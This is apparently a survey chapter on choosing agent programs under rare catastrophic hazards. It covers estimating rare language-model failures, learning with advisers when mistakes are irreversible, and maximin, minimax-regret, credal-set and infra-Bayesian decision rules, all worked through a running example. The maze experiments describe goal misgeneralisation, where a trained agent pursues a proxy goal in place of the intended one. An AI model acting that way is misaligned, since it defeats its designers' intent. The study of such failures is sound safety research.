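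When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the highest. They tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as the test set contained, because checking larger ones would be too expensive.

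These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest values already follow the trend that holds for more extreme ones. They also require hazards that produce near misses. The hazard in the running example produces none, because the plain program never suffers the large loss in the ordinary environment and always suffers it in the hazardous one. Even a million ordinary runs would therefore give the designer only zeros, with no trend to extrapolate.

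Angell and colleagues combine this approach with their more efficient estimates. Jones and colleagues had mostly measured the probability of a specific phrase or keyword, which they could calculate with little compute. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any answer that the judge labels harmful, and use these estimates to predict average and worst-case risk on new queries.

### Estimating from a model's internals

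Sometimes finding a failure is much harder than estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a code made by scrambling the input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability. Analyzing how a model works might therefore reveal a hazard that no search can find.

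Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on three small language models by estimating how often a given token would be the model's top choice when the input was random text of a specified kind. They ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

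The main method that doesn't use a search splits the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. It did better than plain sampling but worse than the two search methods.

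*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found a weakness in that comparison. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which a designer wouldn't have, to adjust all estimates before scoring them. The method based on recombined activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

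Parulekar and Liu propose a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, the chance of passing all six is one in a million, though no single stage is rare. Their estimates were less biased than those made by recombining activations, but the errors varied more from token to token. Which method did better depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates.

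In the running example, if L is 1,000, a designer who overestimates p by more than a factor of ten keeps an unnecessary check and loses 0.009 per run. If L is 100,000, a designer who underestimates p by more than a factor of ten removes a necessary check and loses 0.09 per run. A designer who estimates p as zero removes the check however large L is. A method that tends to overestimate p is therefore safer for severe hazards.

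*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no samples. The method describes the distribution of inputs by its averages, its correlations and some higher-order statistics, and calculates how each layer of the network changes them. With about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30%. At such low probabilities, plain sampling with the same amount of computation is less accurate than guessing zero.

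The longer-term aim is to train models on such estimates. Ordinary training may never sample a rare danger, in which case the model learns nothing about it. A calculated estimate could include the danger in every training step. So far the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, not for trained ones. In a small training experiment, it was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method. It also requires a formal description of the input distribution, which designers can write down for a board game but not for most of the real world.

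### Learning when one mistake is final

All these methods let the designer observe or calculate failures safely, but an agent that learns in the real world may not survive its first failure. Most theorems about learning avoid this problem by assuming either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can recover from every mistake. Without such an assumption, no learner can always do well. For example, if one of two identical switches destroys the agent and nothing indicates which, any agent that has to press one has at best an even chance of surviving.

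An adviser who knows more can supply the missing information. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studies an agent that can hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The theorem assumes that the adviser never takes an action that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve, and that in every state it has at least some fixed, nonzero probability of taking an optimal action. The second assumption still allows the adviser to choose suboptimal actions most of the time.

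The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment, one of which must be true. It acts alone when it has enough evidence that an action is safe and delegates otherwise. Kosoy proves that, as the agent's planning horizon grows, its average loss compared with the optimal policy approaches zero, even though the environment contains traps and never resets.

Perfect safety is a demanding assumption to make about the adviser when the hazard is rare. The adviser has to act correctly in a situation it may never have seen, and one of the agent's hypotheses must already include the hazard. People who understand a danger well might meet this standard, but the staff at Fukushima, who faced a situation their manual didn't cover, could not have been sure of doing so.

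Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) don't require a perfect helper in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help in a fixed share of rounds or almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

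If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help approaches zero over time, and so does the difference between the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's. The mentor must answer every request by showing what it would do in the current situation, and an action it would take in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments in which actions have lasting effects.

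The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, so it doesn't rule out catastrophes that the mentor would also cause. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it will probably cause one within a million rounds, and so will an agent that matches it. The agent also relies on how unfamiliar a situation looks to decide when to ask the mentor for help, so it may not ask about a hazard that looks almost the same as an ordinary situation but calls for a different action. The theorem's assumption about similar situations excludes this kind of hazard.

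## Does judging a program by its worst environment solve the problem?

A designer who can't estimate a hazard's probability could choose programs by a rule that doesn't use it. The simplest such rule is maximin. For each program, the designer finds the environment in which it has the lowest utility, then picks the program whose lowest utility is highest. Maximin therefore replaces the sum Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E) with

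min over E of V(l, M, E),

and the probabilities disappear. (Statisticians who measure losses instead of utilities call the same rule minimax.)

In the running example, maximin rejects the plain program whether the hazard occurs once in ten runs or once in 10³⁰. But it ranks the idle program first, ahead of the checking program, so the designer gives up 0.99 in almost every run to gain 0.01 in one run in a million.

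The economist John Harsanyi raised this kind of objection in 1975. Suppose someone who lives in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which they can reach only by plane. The worst that can happen if they fly is that they die in a crash, so under maximin they should take the dull job, however safe the flight. Harsanyi said that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, and he thought it irrational to let an extremely unlikely event settle a decision.

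Maximin also selects the idle program only because of a tiny difference in utility. If doing nothing in the hazardous environment had a utility of −0.02 instead of 0, maximin would select the checking program.

### An environment in which every program fails

Suppose the designer adds a third environment, in which an earthquake destroys the machine and every program gets −2,000. All three programs now have the same lowest utility, so maximin ranks the plain program as high as the others, however unlikely the earthquake is. The designer could break the tie by comparing the programs' second-worst environments, but that would only restore the earlier ranking, with the idle program first.

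If the programs don't tie exactly, trivial differences decide the result. Suppose each program finishes one ordinary run before the earthquake. The plain program ends at −1,999, the checking program at −1,999.01 and the idle program at −2,000. Maximin now picks the plain program, because the hazard's loss of 1,000 is no longer any program's worst case.

Worst-case asymptotic bounded optimality has the same flaw, because it also compares programs by their lowest values, separately for each complexity level n. Suppose that for every n there is an environment of that complexity in which all programs get −2,000 at any machine speed, and that no program gets less in any environment. Every program's lowest value is then −2,000, so all of them, including the idle one, qualify without needing a faster machine.

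The definition works better for the classical problems it generalises, such as sorting. Russell and Subramanian prove that for these problems, a program is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when it is optimal in the usual sense of complexity theory. The worst running time still separates good sorting programs from bad ones because a correct program can sort any list, whereas an agent in the physical world may face environments in which no program can succeed.

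### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a different worst-case rule, minimax regret, in 1951. A program's regret in an environment is the gap between its utility and the best utility any available program achieves there. Minimax regret picks the program whose highest regret across all environments is lowest. The table gives the regrets in the running example, including the earthquake that leaves every program with a utility of −2,000.

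| Program | Ordinary environment | Hazardous environment | Earthquake | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Checking | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Minimax regret picks the checking program. The earthquake doesn't affect this choice, because no program could have done better in it. If the programs finish an ordinary run before the earthquake, their regrets in that environment are 0, 0.01 and 1, which leaves the last column unchanged.

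The rule also guarantees that, whatever the hazard's probability, the checking program's expected utility is at most 0.01 below that of the best program for that probability. The plain program falls about 1,000 short of the best program if the hazard is certain.

Under minimax regret, however, the designer keeps the check even when it is wasteful. In the running example, this rule chooses the checking program whenever c is smaller than both L and 1, regardless of p. It therefore keeps the check against all five of the frequent and rare hazards compared earlier, while maximising expected utility keeps it against only two. Even if the check lowered utility by 0.5, the designer would include it, losing 500,000 units over a million runs to prevent a loss of about 1,000.

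Minimax regret doesn't fully escape Harsanyi's objection either. If the machine couldn't run the checking program, the designer would have to choose between regrets of 1,000 and 1, and would switch the agent off whatever the value of p, even zero. Harsanyi's traveller would also stay in New York, because dying in a crash involves far more regret than missing a good job. The rule gives a sensible answer in the running example only because the checking program happens to be available and protects against the catastrophe at little loss.

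### Which environments, and which rivals?

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but its result depends heavily on which environments the designer lists. Suppose there are N separate hazards, each of which causes a loss of 1,000 unless the program runs a specific check for it, and each check causes a loss of 0.01. A program that runs every check has a maximum regret of 0.01N, and one that omits any of them has a maximum regret of at least 1,000. The idle program's maximum regret remains 1. Once the list has more than 100 hazards, the idle program therefore has the lowest maximum regret, even if the total probability of the hazards is less than one in a billion.

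The minimax-regret choice also depends on which other programs the machine can run. Suppose that a machine with more memory can also hold a salvage program, which gains 5 in the hazardous environment but loses 10 in the ordinary one. Its highest regret is 11, so the designer would not use it. But it raises the best achievable utility in the hazardous environment from 0 to 5. The highest regrets of the other programs become 1,005 for the plain program, 5.01 for the checking program and 5 for the idle one, so the idle program is now the minimax-regret choice. Under maximin or expected utility, adding a program never changes how the others rank against each other.

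The highest regret can also fail to distinguish between programs when none of them can avoid a large regret in some environment. Suppose that in two further environments every program has to press one of two identical switches, and the wrong one loses 10,000. The environments differ only in which switch is wrong, so a program that always presses the same one has a regret of 10,000 in one of them. The plain program's regret of 1,000 in the hazardous environment then no longer affects its highest regret, and all the programs tie.

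In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the term "irreducible" for regret that no single policy can avoid. They note that a large amount of it in one environment removes the incentive to improve in others. One remedy is to minimise the highest regret first and then, among the programs that tie, reduce regret in the remaining environments. In the switch example, this rule would again select the checking program.

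### The probabilities hidden in a worst-case rule

A program that chooses at random can do better in its worst environment than one that behaves in a fixed way. Suppose exactly one of two sensors is faulty, and a machine has time to check only one. It loses 1,000 if it misses the faulty sensor. A program that always checks the same sensor loses the full 1,000 when the other is faulty. A program that tosses a coin to choose loses 500 on average, whichever sensor is faulty. This helps only if nothing in the environment can predict the toss.

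If each sensor is instead equally likely to be the faulty one, every program loses 500 on average, whether or not it flips a coin. The best randomised program's worst-case expected loss equals the lowest expected loss any program can achieve under the distribution that is hardest for the designer, called the least favourable distribution. John von Neumann's minimax theorem proves this equality for any finite set of programs and environments. The two losses can differ when there are infinitely many environments.

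The computer scientist Andrew Yao applied the theorem to algorithms. To show that no randomised algorithm can guarantee a certain speed on every input, it is enough to find one distribution of inputs on which every deterministic algorithm is slower than that on average. Computer scientists often prove limits on randomised algorithms this way.

For the choice between programs, the theorem means that a worst-case rule doesn't do away with probabilities. The program it picks is also an average-case choice, for a distribution that the designer never stated. Let h be the probability of the hazard in that distribution. The expected utilities in the running example are

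- Plain: 1 − 1,001h.
- Checking: 0.99 − h.
- Idle: 0.

The least favourable h minimises the value of the best of the three programs. That value cannot fall below 0, because the idle program is always available, and it reaches 0 once h is at least 0.99. A designer who uses maximin therefore chooses as if at least 99% sure that the hazard will strike.

For minimax regret, the expected regrets are

- Plain: 1,000h.
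- Checking: 0.01.
- Idle: 1 − h.

Here the least favourable h maximises the smallest expected regret. Any h between 10⁻⁵ and 0.99 does this, giving an expected regret of 0.01. The lower limit is c/L, the probability above which the check raises expected utility. Using minimax regret therefore amounts to treating the hazard as at least ten times as likely as it is, which is a much milder exaggeration than maximin's.

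Both rules derive these probabilities from the utilities alone. If the hazard's loss rose to a billion, the lower limit for minimax regret would fall to 10⁻¹¹, even if the hazard's frequency stayed the same. The 300,000 clean runs that would justify omitting the check would not change either rule's answer. Using such evidence without committing to a single value of p requires a different approach that uses a set of probability distributions.

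### A distribution under which the average is already the worst case

The average-case and worst-case standards nearly agree on running time when inputs follow the universal distribution. This distribution gives an input x a probability of about 2^−K(x), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x, so it favours simple inputs much as AIXI's weights favour simple environments. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, prove that under this distribution the average running time of any algorithm that always halts is of the same order as its worst-case running time.

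Their main example is Quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort takes about n log n steps on average to sort n items if all orderings are equally likely, but about n² in the worst case. The worst case typically occurs when the list is already sorted or almost sorted. Such lists are easy to describe, so the universal distribution gives them a high probability, which raises the average to the order of n².

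For any such algorithm and any input length, a short program can run the algorithm on every input of that length and find the first one that takes the longest. Because this program is short, the universal distribution gives that input at least a fixed share, 1/k, of the total probability for its length. The average running time is therefore at least 1/k of the worst. The constant k grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe the worst inputs, so if the description takes 20 bits, k is about a million.

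A designer who averages over the universal distribution does not automatically protect against the worst environment. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, but in the running example a constant factor determines whether the check is worth running. One millionth of a loss of 1,000 is 0.001, which is less than the 0.01 lost by running the check. The universal distribution supplies a value for p, but the condition pL > c still applies. Roughly speaking, a hazard that takes 16 bits to describe would have a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is high enough to justify the check, while one that takes 17 bits would be too improbable.

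Utilities also differ from running times. Gains in ordinary environments can offset a loss in a hazardous one, whereas running times are never negative, so nothing can offset the time a slow input adds to the average. And adding 1,000 to every utility changes the ratio between the average and the worst case without changing which program is best, so it means little to say that the two utilities agree up to a constant factor.

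### Environments that predict the program

Maximin and minimax regret both need a limit on which environments count. Suppose an environment contains a copy of the agent program, computes its next action, and gives the agent a utility of −2,000 if it takes that action. An agent that takes any other action gets 0. If the designer's list includes one such environment for each program, every program has a lowest utility of −2,000, so maximin ranks them equally.

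Minimax regret also fails here. Unlike the earthquake, an environment that penalizes the checking program leaves other programs unharmed, so the checking program's regret there is 2,000. Every other program has the same regret in the environment built to penalize it. All programs therefore have the same maximum regret, and the plain program's regret of 1,000 in the original hazard does not affect the comparison.

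Excluding complicated environments doesn't necessarily help, because an environment of this kind need not be much more complicated than the program. The clearest proof concerns prediction. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. For any such predictor, he constructs a sequence that it always gets wrong:

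1. Run the predictor on the digits so far.
2. Write down the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat.

A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its output, so the sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n itself. Legg also shows that such predictors exist and need only slightly more than n bits, given unlimited time and data.

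Randomising offers limited protection, because each digit in the sequence can be the one the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance. Limiting the environment's computing time doesn't remove the problem, since reversing a digit takes very little computation. Legg points out that the result holds for any measure of complexity under which reversing a digit adds little complexity.

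A designer therefore needs a reason to believe that nothing in the environment can predict the agent. This is easy to believe of earthquakes and worn-out sensors, whose behaviour doesn't depend on what the program would do, but harder to believe when thousands of people can download and test the program. An average-case standard remains usable even if it includes environments that predict the agent, as long as their total probability is small.

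### Reasons for assuming the worst

Whether a worst-case standard makes sense depends on why the designer uses it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons that people often confuse, and each requires a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

There is a stronger case for judging a program by its worst environment when an opponent is searching for weaknesses. If one input in a million makes a program fail, an attacker who tries enough inputs will probably find one and can then reuse it, so the failure's rarity in normal use no longer protects the program. In effect, the attacker replaces the ordinary distribution of inputs with something close to the least favourable one, which is what maximin assumes. If attacks come in nearly every run, switching the agent off may be the best choice. If they come in one run in a thousand, the checking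 program has the highest expected utility of the three programs.

This differs from a case in which most of the available options are bad but nobody is selecting the worst of them. For instance, a training process might choose among many possible programs without favouring dangerous ones. The chance of a safe result then depends on the proportion of programs that are safe. If half are safe and each is equally likely to be chosen, that chance is one half, and assuming the worst would be a mistake.

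Cryptographers assume the worst for another reason. They design codes as if someone intercepted every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under this assumption also works under any milder one. They want a general solution, so a far-fetched assumption does no harm as long as a solution exists. In the running example, this generality means losing 0.01 per run with the checking program and almost 1 with the idle one.

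Shlegeris also mentions plans that can fail in a hundred different ways, each unlikely. Such failures deserve attention because of their combined probability. This is an average-case argument, like the one for a single check that covers several faults, and it does not depend on a worst-case rule.

The hazard in the running example fits none of the first three reasons well. It is a rare fault with a fixed probability, nobody is trying to cause it, and protecting against it lowers utility in every run. The case for worst-case reasoning is much stronger when hazards come from people who can study the program.

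### Minimax regret in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether training for low regret prevents goal misgeneralisation. This happens when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. In their main example, a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. It may instead learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere.

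Training a mouse to get a high average reward for finding cheese in mazes can provably produce one that always heads for the corner instead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and reaching the cheese and reaching the corner call for different behaviour in a fraction α of training mazes. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most α on average. If training is only guaranteed to find a policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this mouse. The mouse will then do badly once most mazes have the cheese somewhere else. For the same reason, near-optimal programs in general can fail badly in rare environments.

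Their second theorem concerns policies within ε of the lowest achievable maximum regret. Because the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each maze, so its average regret is also at most ε under any distribution of mazes.

A machine with limited resources usually can't run a policy that is best in every environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to restricted sets of policies, but the guarantee is weaker because the shortfall can now also include the difference between the lowest achievable maximum regret and the lowest expected regret under the actual distribution. In the running example, the checking program achieves the first, 0.01, and the plain program achieves the second, 0.001. By including the check, the designer gives up exactly the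 difference, 0.009.

The experiments used three tasks in simulated mazes:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse has to reach the cheese and might learn to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, it has to reach the cheese and might learn to go to the dish on which the cheese usually lies.
- In Keys and Chests, it has to open chests with keys. Keys are scarce in most training mazes, so it might learn to collect more than it needs.

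The share α of training mazes that separated the intended goal from the wrong one ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and was also set to zero and 100%. The final test used only mazes designed to separate the goals. Ordinary training drew mazes at random from the training distribution. Two other methods kept a store of 4,096 mazes with high estimated regret and trained on these more often. The simpler method could only reuse mazes it had already drawn, while ACCEL also made altered copies of them.

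Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests until α reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, an α of 1% was enough to prevent this. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, even one in 100,000, but only when it was given the best possible score for each maze.

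Designers rarely have that information. The alternative was to estimate regret by comparing the mouse's current score with its highest score so far in the same maze. In Keys and Chests, the mouse seldom scored well by chance in the mazes that mattered, so the estimates were too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When α was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its alterations could create mazes that separated the goals. The regret-based methods can therefore miss a hazard for the same reasons other searches can.

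The regret-based runs took about 80 minutes in the two cheese tasks, compared with 40 for ordinary training. The extra time alone doesn't explain the improvement. In Cheese on a Dish, ordinary training with 1.5 billion steps still did worse at very low shares than most regret-based methods with 200 million. However, the thresholds depend on details of the set-up. The mouse's input represented the dish six times and the cheese only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the input represented each of them once, ordinary training was also fairly robust at low shares.

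Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on the mazes with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret, following maximin. These agents performed badly even in the ordinary mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 80% of the stored mazes for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes. The agents probably failed because the mouse almost never received a reward to learn from. Unsolvable mazes have no regret, so the regret-based methods did not prioritize storing them.

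These results support minimax regret over maximin as a training objective, and they cover shares almost as low as the hazard's probability in the running example. But failing a rare maze was no worse than failing a common one, and failures in simulation did no harm. Seeing the cheese also took the mouse no extra time. The failure came from imperfect training, so the experiments don't show what happens when protection takes extra time in every run, as the check does.

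## Does guarding against a set of probability distributions do better?

Clean test runs tell a designer something about p without fixing its exact value. To use them, the designer can keep every probability distribution that fits the evidence, in a credal set C. Each program is then worth its lowest expected utility under any distribution P in the set, and the designer picks the program l that maximises

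min over P in C of Σ P(E) · V(l, M, E).

If C contains only one distribution, this is ordinary bounded optimality. If C contains every possible distribution, the lowest average comes from the one that makes the program's worst environment certain, so the rule becomes maximin. (Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst outcomes, is also a worst case over a particular set of distributions.)

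In the running example, a distribution is a value of p. The plain and checking programs both do worse on average as p rises, so only the highest p in the set matters. For that value, the table uses the 95% upper confidence limit, which is about 3/n after n clean runs.

| Evidence | Highest p in the set | Plain | Checking | Idle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1,000 | −0.01 | 0 | Idle |
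| 10,000 clean runs | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6997 | 0.9897 | 0 | Checking |
| 300,000 clean runs | 10⁻⁵ | 0.98999 | 0.98999 | 0 | Plain and checking tie |
| 3 million clean runs | 10⁻⁶ | 0.998999 | 0.989999 | 0 | Plain |

The designer keeps the check until the evidence shows that it is wasteful. A single clean run is enough to rule out the idle program, because it lowers the 95% limit on p to 0.95, where the checking program is worth 0.04. If p is really 10⁻⁶, not knowing this loses the designer about 2,700 units in total, because the check stays in place for the first 300,000 runs.

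The confidence level is still the designer's choice. At 99.9% instead of 95%, the tie comes after about 690,000 clean runs.

### Why not average over the set?

A designer who is unsure of p could instead assign a probability to each possible value and average the values using those probabilities, but this gives a single p again and so leads back to ordinary expected utility. The best-known defence of using the whole set is *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), a working paper published in a journal in 1989.

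A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg motivates using a set of probability distributions. Urn A contains 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn. They typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this, because black and red would each need a probability below one half, and the two must add up to one. If people instead consider every share of black balls from 40% to 60% and judge each bet by its worst case, either bet on urn B has an expected value of $40, and either bet on urn A has an expected value of $50.

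Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of conditions exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are less so:

- Certainty-independence: if someone prefers f to g, mixing both with the same sure outcome doesn't change the preference. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixtures with any option, sure or not.
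- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The second condition allows for hedging, as in the choice between two sensors. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

The theorem shows that this kind of caution is consistent, but it doesn't establish that a rational designer must be cautious or which distributions belong in the set.

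### One distribution with room for error

A designer may have an estimate but no test data to put limits on it. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) represent doubt about an estimate by mixing it with a "contamination", a second distribution that may be quite different. Let η be the weight of the contamination. If the contamination can be any distribution q over the listed environments, the credal set consists of all distributions

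(1 − η) · p(E) + η · q(E).

The worst q for a program puts all its probability on that program's worst environment. The program's value is therefore

(1 − η) · (expected utility) + η · (utility in its worst environment).

This is bounded optimality when η is 0 and maximin when η is 1. Chichilnisky's criterion has a similar form, but the second term here is the worst result, so the criterion also responds to a hazard with a definite probability. In the running example, the values are

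- Plain: (1 − η) × 0.998999 − 1,000η.
- Checking: (1 − η) × 0.989999 − 0.01η.
- Idle: 0.

The checking program does better than the plain one when 999.99η exceeds 0.009(1 − η), that is, when η is above about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The idle program does best only when η is above 0.99.

For the plain program, the contamination raises the hazard's probability by almost exactly η. The check is worth running when that probability exceeds c/L, or 10⁻⁵. The designer's own estimate is 10⁻⁶, so the lower threshold for η is about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A designer who is less than 99.9991% sure of the distribution, and who prepares for the worst in the remaining cases, should therefore keep the check.

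Almost nobody could claim to be that sure without testing, since ruling out an extra probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶ takes about 330,000 clean runs. But if almost any doubt is enough to keep a check, the rule will also keep many useless ones. When η = 0.001, the rule keeps a check with c = 0.01 against a hazard with a loss of 1,000, even if the designer estimates the hazard's probability at 10⁻³⁰.

It is hard to justify a particular η. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, consider a person who is almost certain of one distribution but fears being completely wrong and knowing nothing about the true one. They give conditions on the person's choices that lead to preferences of this kind. In that approach the weight is part of the person's own preferences, and someone else may reasonably have a different one.

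A record of past estimates would be a more objective basis for choosing η, but it doesn't translate directly into a value. If one in 1,000 comparable estimates turned out to be 100 times too low, setting η to 0.001 would treat the hazard as certain to strike in each of those cases. But p would be only 10⁻⁴ in those cases, which would add about 10⁻⁷ to the hazard's average probability, far less than the 9 × 10⁻⁶ needed to justify the check.

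A single η also works badly when there are several hazards. Suppose again that there are N hazards, each needing its own check, and that the designer's distribution makes each extremely unlikely. With an η of 10⁻⁴, leaving even one hazard unguarded lowers a program's value by about 0.1, because the worst case is then a loss of 1,000. Running nine checks out of ten therefore gains nothing, and the designer should run all the checks if there are fewer than ten and none if there are more.

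Giving each hazard its own range of probabilities avoids this. If all the probabilities can be at their upper limits together, the agent keeps a check only when the upper limit for its hazard, multiplied by L, exceeds c. Separate ranges require more judgement or data, but they make better use of both.

### Agents that learn

Standard theorems about agents that learn while they work usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this assumption is often unrealistic, because the physical world is far too complex for any agent in it to compute.

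Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses partial descriptions instead. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. Whenever the agent takes that action, the environment may follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows may depend on the agent's earlier actions. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a self-driving car. The car can predict some of what other cars do from physical laws and common habits, but the quirks of individual drivers don't follow any distribution it could learn. A partial hypothesis can describe the laws and habits without specifying the quirks.

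Learning raises a difficulty that a designer avoids by choosing a whole program in advance. Suppose a warning light comes on half the time, and the agent's set contains two distributions, A and B. If the light stays off, the agent gets 0 under A and 10 under B. If it comes on, the agent can continue, which is worth 10 under A and 6 under B, or stop for repairs, which is worth 7 under both.

Before the light comes on, a plan to carry on guarantees an average of 5 and a plan to stop guarantees 3.5. Once the light is on, carrying on guarantees 6 and stopping guarantees 7. An agent that simply updates both distributions would therefore abandon its plan to carry on.

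The infra-Bayesian updating rule prevents this by recording how much the case that didn't happen contributed to the expected value under each distribution. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), each member of the set consists of a weighted distribution and an offset, which stores this contribution. In the example, the offset is 0 for A and 5 for B. Adding the offsets to the values after the light comes on restores the original comparison of 5 with 3.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

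Aryal and colleagues tested a small agent of this kind on a choice between two options. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gave the same reward with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported losses imply that this chance was 1% per choice and that each run had 100 choices. The agent had to learn which option gave the reward more often, but it assigned no probability to being in a risky world.

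When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that started by believing only 1% were risky had one in 65% of runs. But a Bayesian agent with the correct starting belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with the correct belief. This closely resembles the running example. Always taking the higher-reward option loses about 960 in a risky world, or just under 10 on average over all worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent gave up about 40 in nearly every run to avoid that average loss of 10. It also couldn't discover that it was in a safe world, because it would have had to try the option it was avoiding.

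### What the regret bounds prove

The theorems about infra-Bayesian learning compare the agent with a modest benchmark, V*, which is the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true. Regret after T rounds is T · V* minus the agent's expected total reward.

Appel and Kosoy prove that this regret can grow roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. One of their results improves on the previous best bound, which grew as T^(2/3), for agents that act over repeated episodes with a limited number of states. Ignoring other factors, this lowers the bound over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. If several hypotheses are true, the agent does about as well as the most favourable one guarantees, so a very cautious hypothesis doesn't worsen its performance.

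These bounds don't cover irreversible loss. Every episode begins in the same state, so an agent destroyed in one episode is intact at the start of the next. A hypothesis could represent permanent damage by allowing the reward to be 0 after any action in any round, but then the theorem would guarantee only a reward of 0.

Even for recoverable losses, the bounds are weak when the hazard is rare and severe. They are stated for rewards between 0 and 1, whereas utilities in the running example range from −1,000 to 1. If regret after T runs were exactly √T on the 0-to-1 scale, it would be 1,001 · √T in the example's units. Average regret per run would fall below 0.009, the margin between the plain and checking programs, only after about 12 billion runs. At a probability of one in a million per run, the hazard would occur about 12,000 times in those runs.

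The learner also has to take risks. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a learner that starts with a narrow range of expected results and widens it only when observations fall outside it. It chooses the action with the best worst case within this range, so an action it knows little about can look better than it is. The learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, though pessimistic about what may happen under a given hypothesis. An agent that can't survive a mistake would need another source of information, such as the adviser in Kosoy's earlier theorem.

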